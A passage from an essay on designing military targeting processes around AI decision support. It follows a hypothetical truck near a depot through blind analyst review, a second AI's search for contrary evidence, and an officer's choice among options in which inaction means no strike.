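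These approaches suit different targets. People have time to examine each planned strike on a building, and a general policy is a poor substitute for that examination. For a launcher that is about to fire, most of the judgement has to happen beforehand. In both cases, AI can search for contrary evidence, provided the force measures how often the search succeeds and makes sure people can still act on what it finds.

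### One nomination through a redesigned process

The truck near the depot falls between those cases because it will leave soon but is not attacking anyone. A redesigned process might handle it as follows.

1. At 18:40, software marks a vehicle in the drone's video. An analyst watches the clip without a label and writes "truck, two people loading sacks, contents unknown". She can end the case here if she sees no reason to suspect a military purpose.

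2. The software's label, "ammunition resupply", then appears with its basis: the truck's shape, its location and a month-old report of a similar vehicle. The screen shows that nobody has confirmed the two vehicles are the same. The analyst can reject that match and change the label to "truck, cargo unknown". Both labels stay in the file.

3. At 18:45, a second analyst receives the location but neither label. He calls a unit near the road and sends another drone, which arrives ten minutes later. If it films loose grain and no military equipment, he can recommend dropping the nomination. In this case it films closed sacks, which settles little.

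4. Meanwhile, a second AI searches sources that the first system did not use. It reports a flour mill four kilometres along the road and states that it has no recent information on whether the mill is open. The second analyst can ask the unit to find out, and the answer could end the case or make the military explanation more likely.

5. At 19:00, an officer receives the file with four options: drop the case, follow the truck, send a patrol to stop it, or strike. A lawyer and a policy adviser give their views. Refusing takes no more work than approving, and if the officer makes no decision before the truck leaves, nobody attacks it.

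6. If the officer orders a strike, someone watches the live video and can cancel until the weapon's last point of recall, for instance because a bus has pulled up beside the truck.

The process takes 20 minutes, and the truck may be gone before the officer decides. While the cargo is unknown, the officer has reason to follow the truck, because the law presumes it is civilian and following it may reveal more. But if the sacks hide shells and the drone loses the truck in the dark, those shells may hit the officer's own troops that night.
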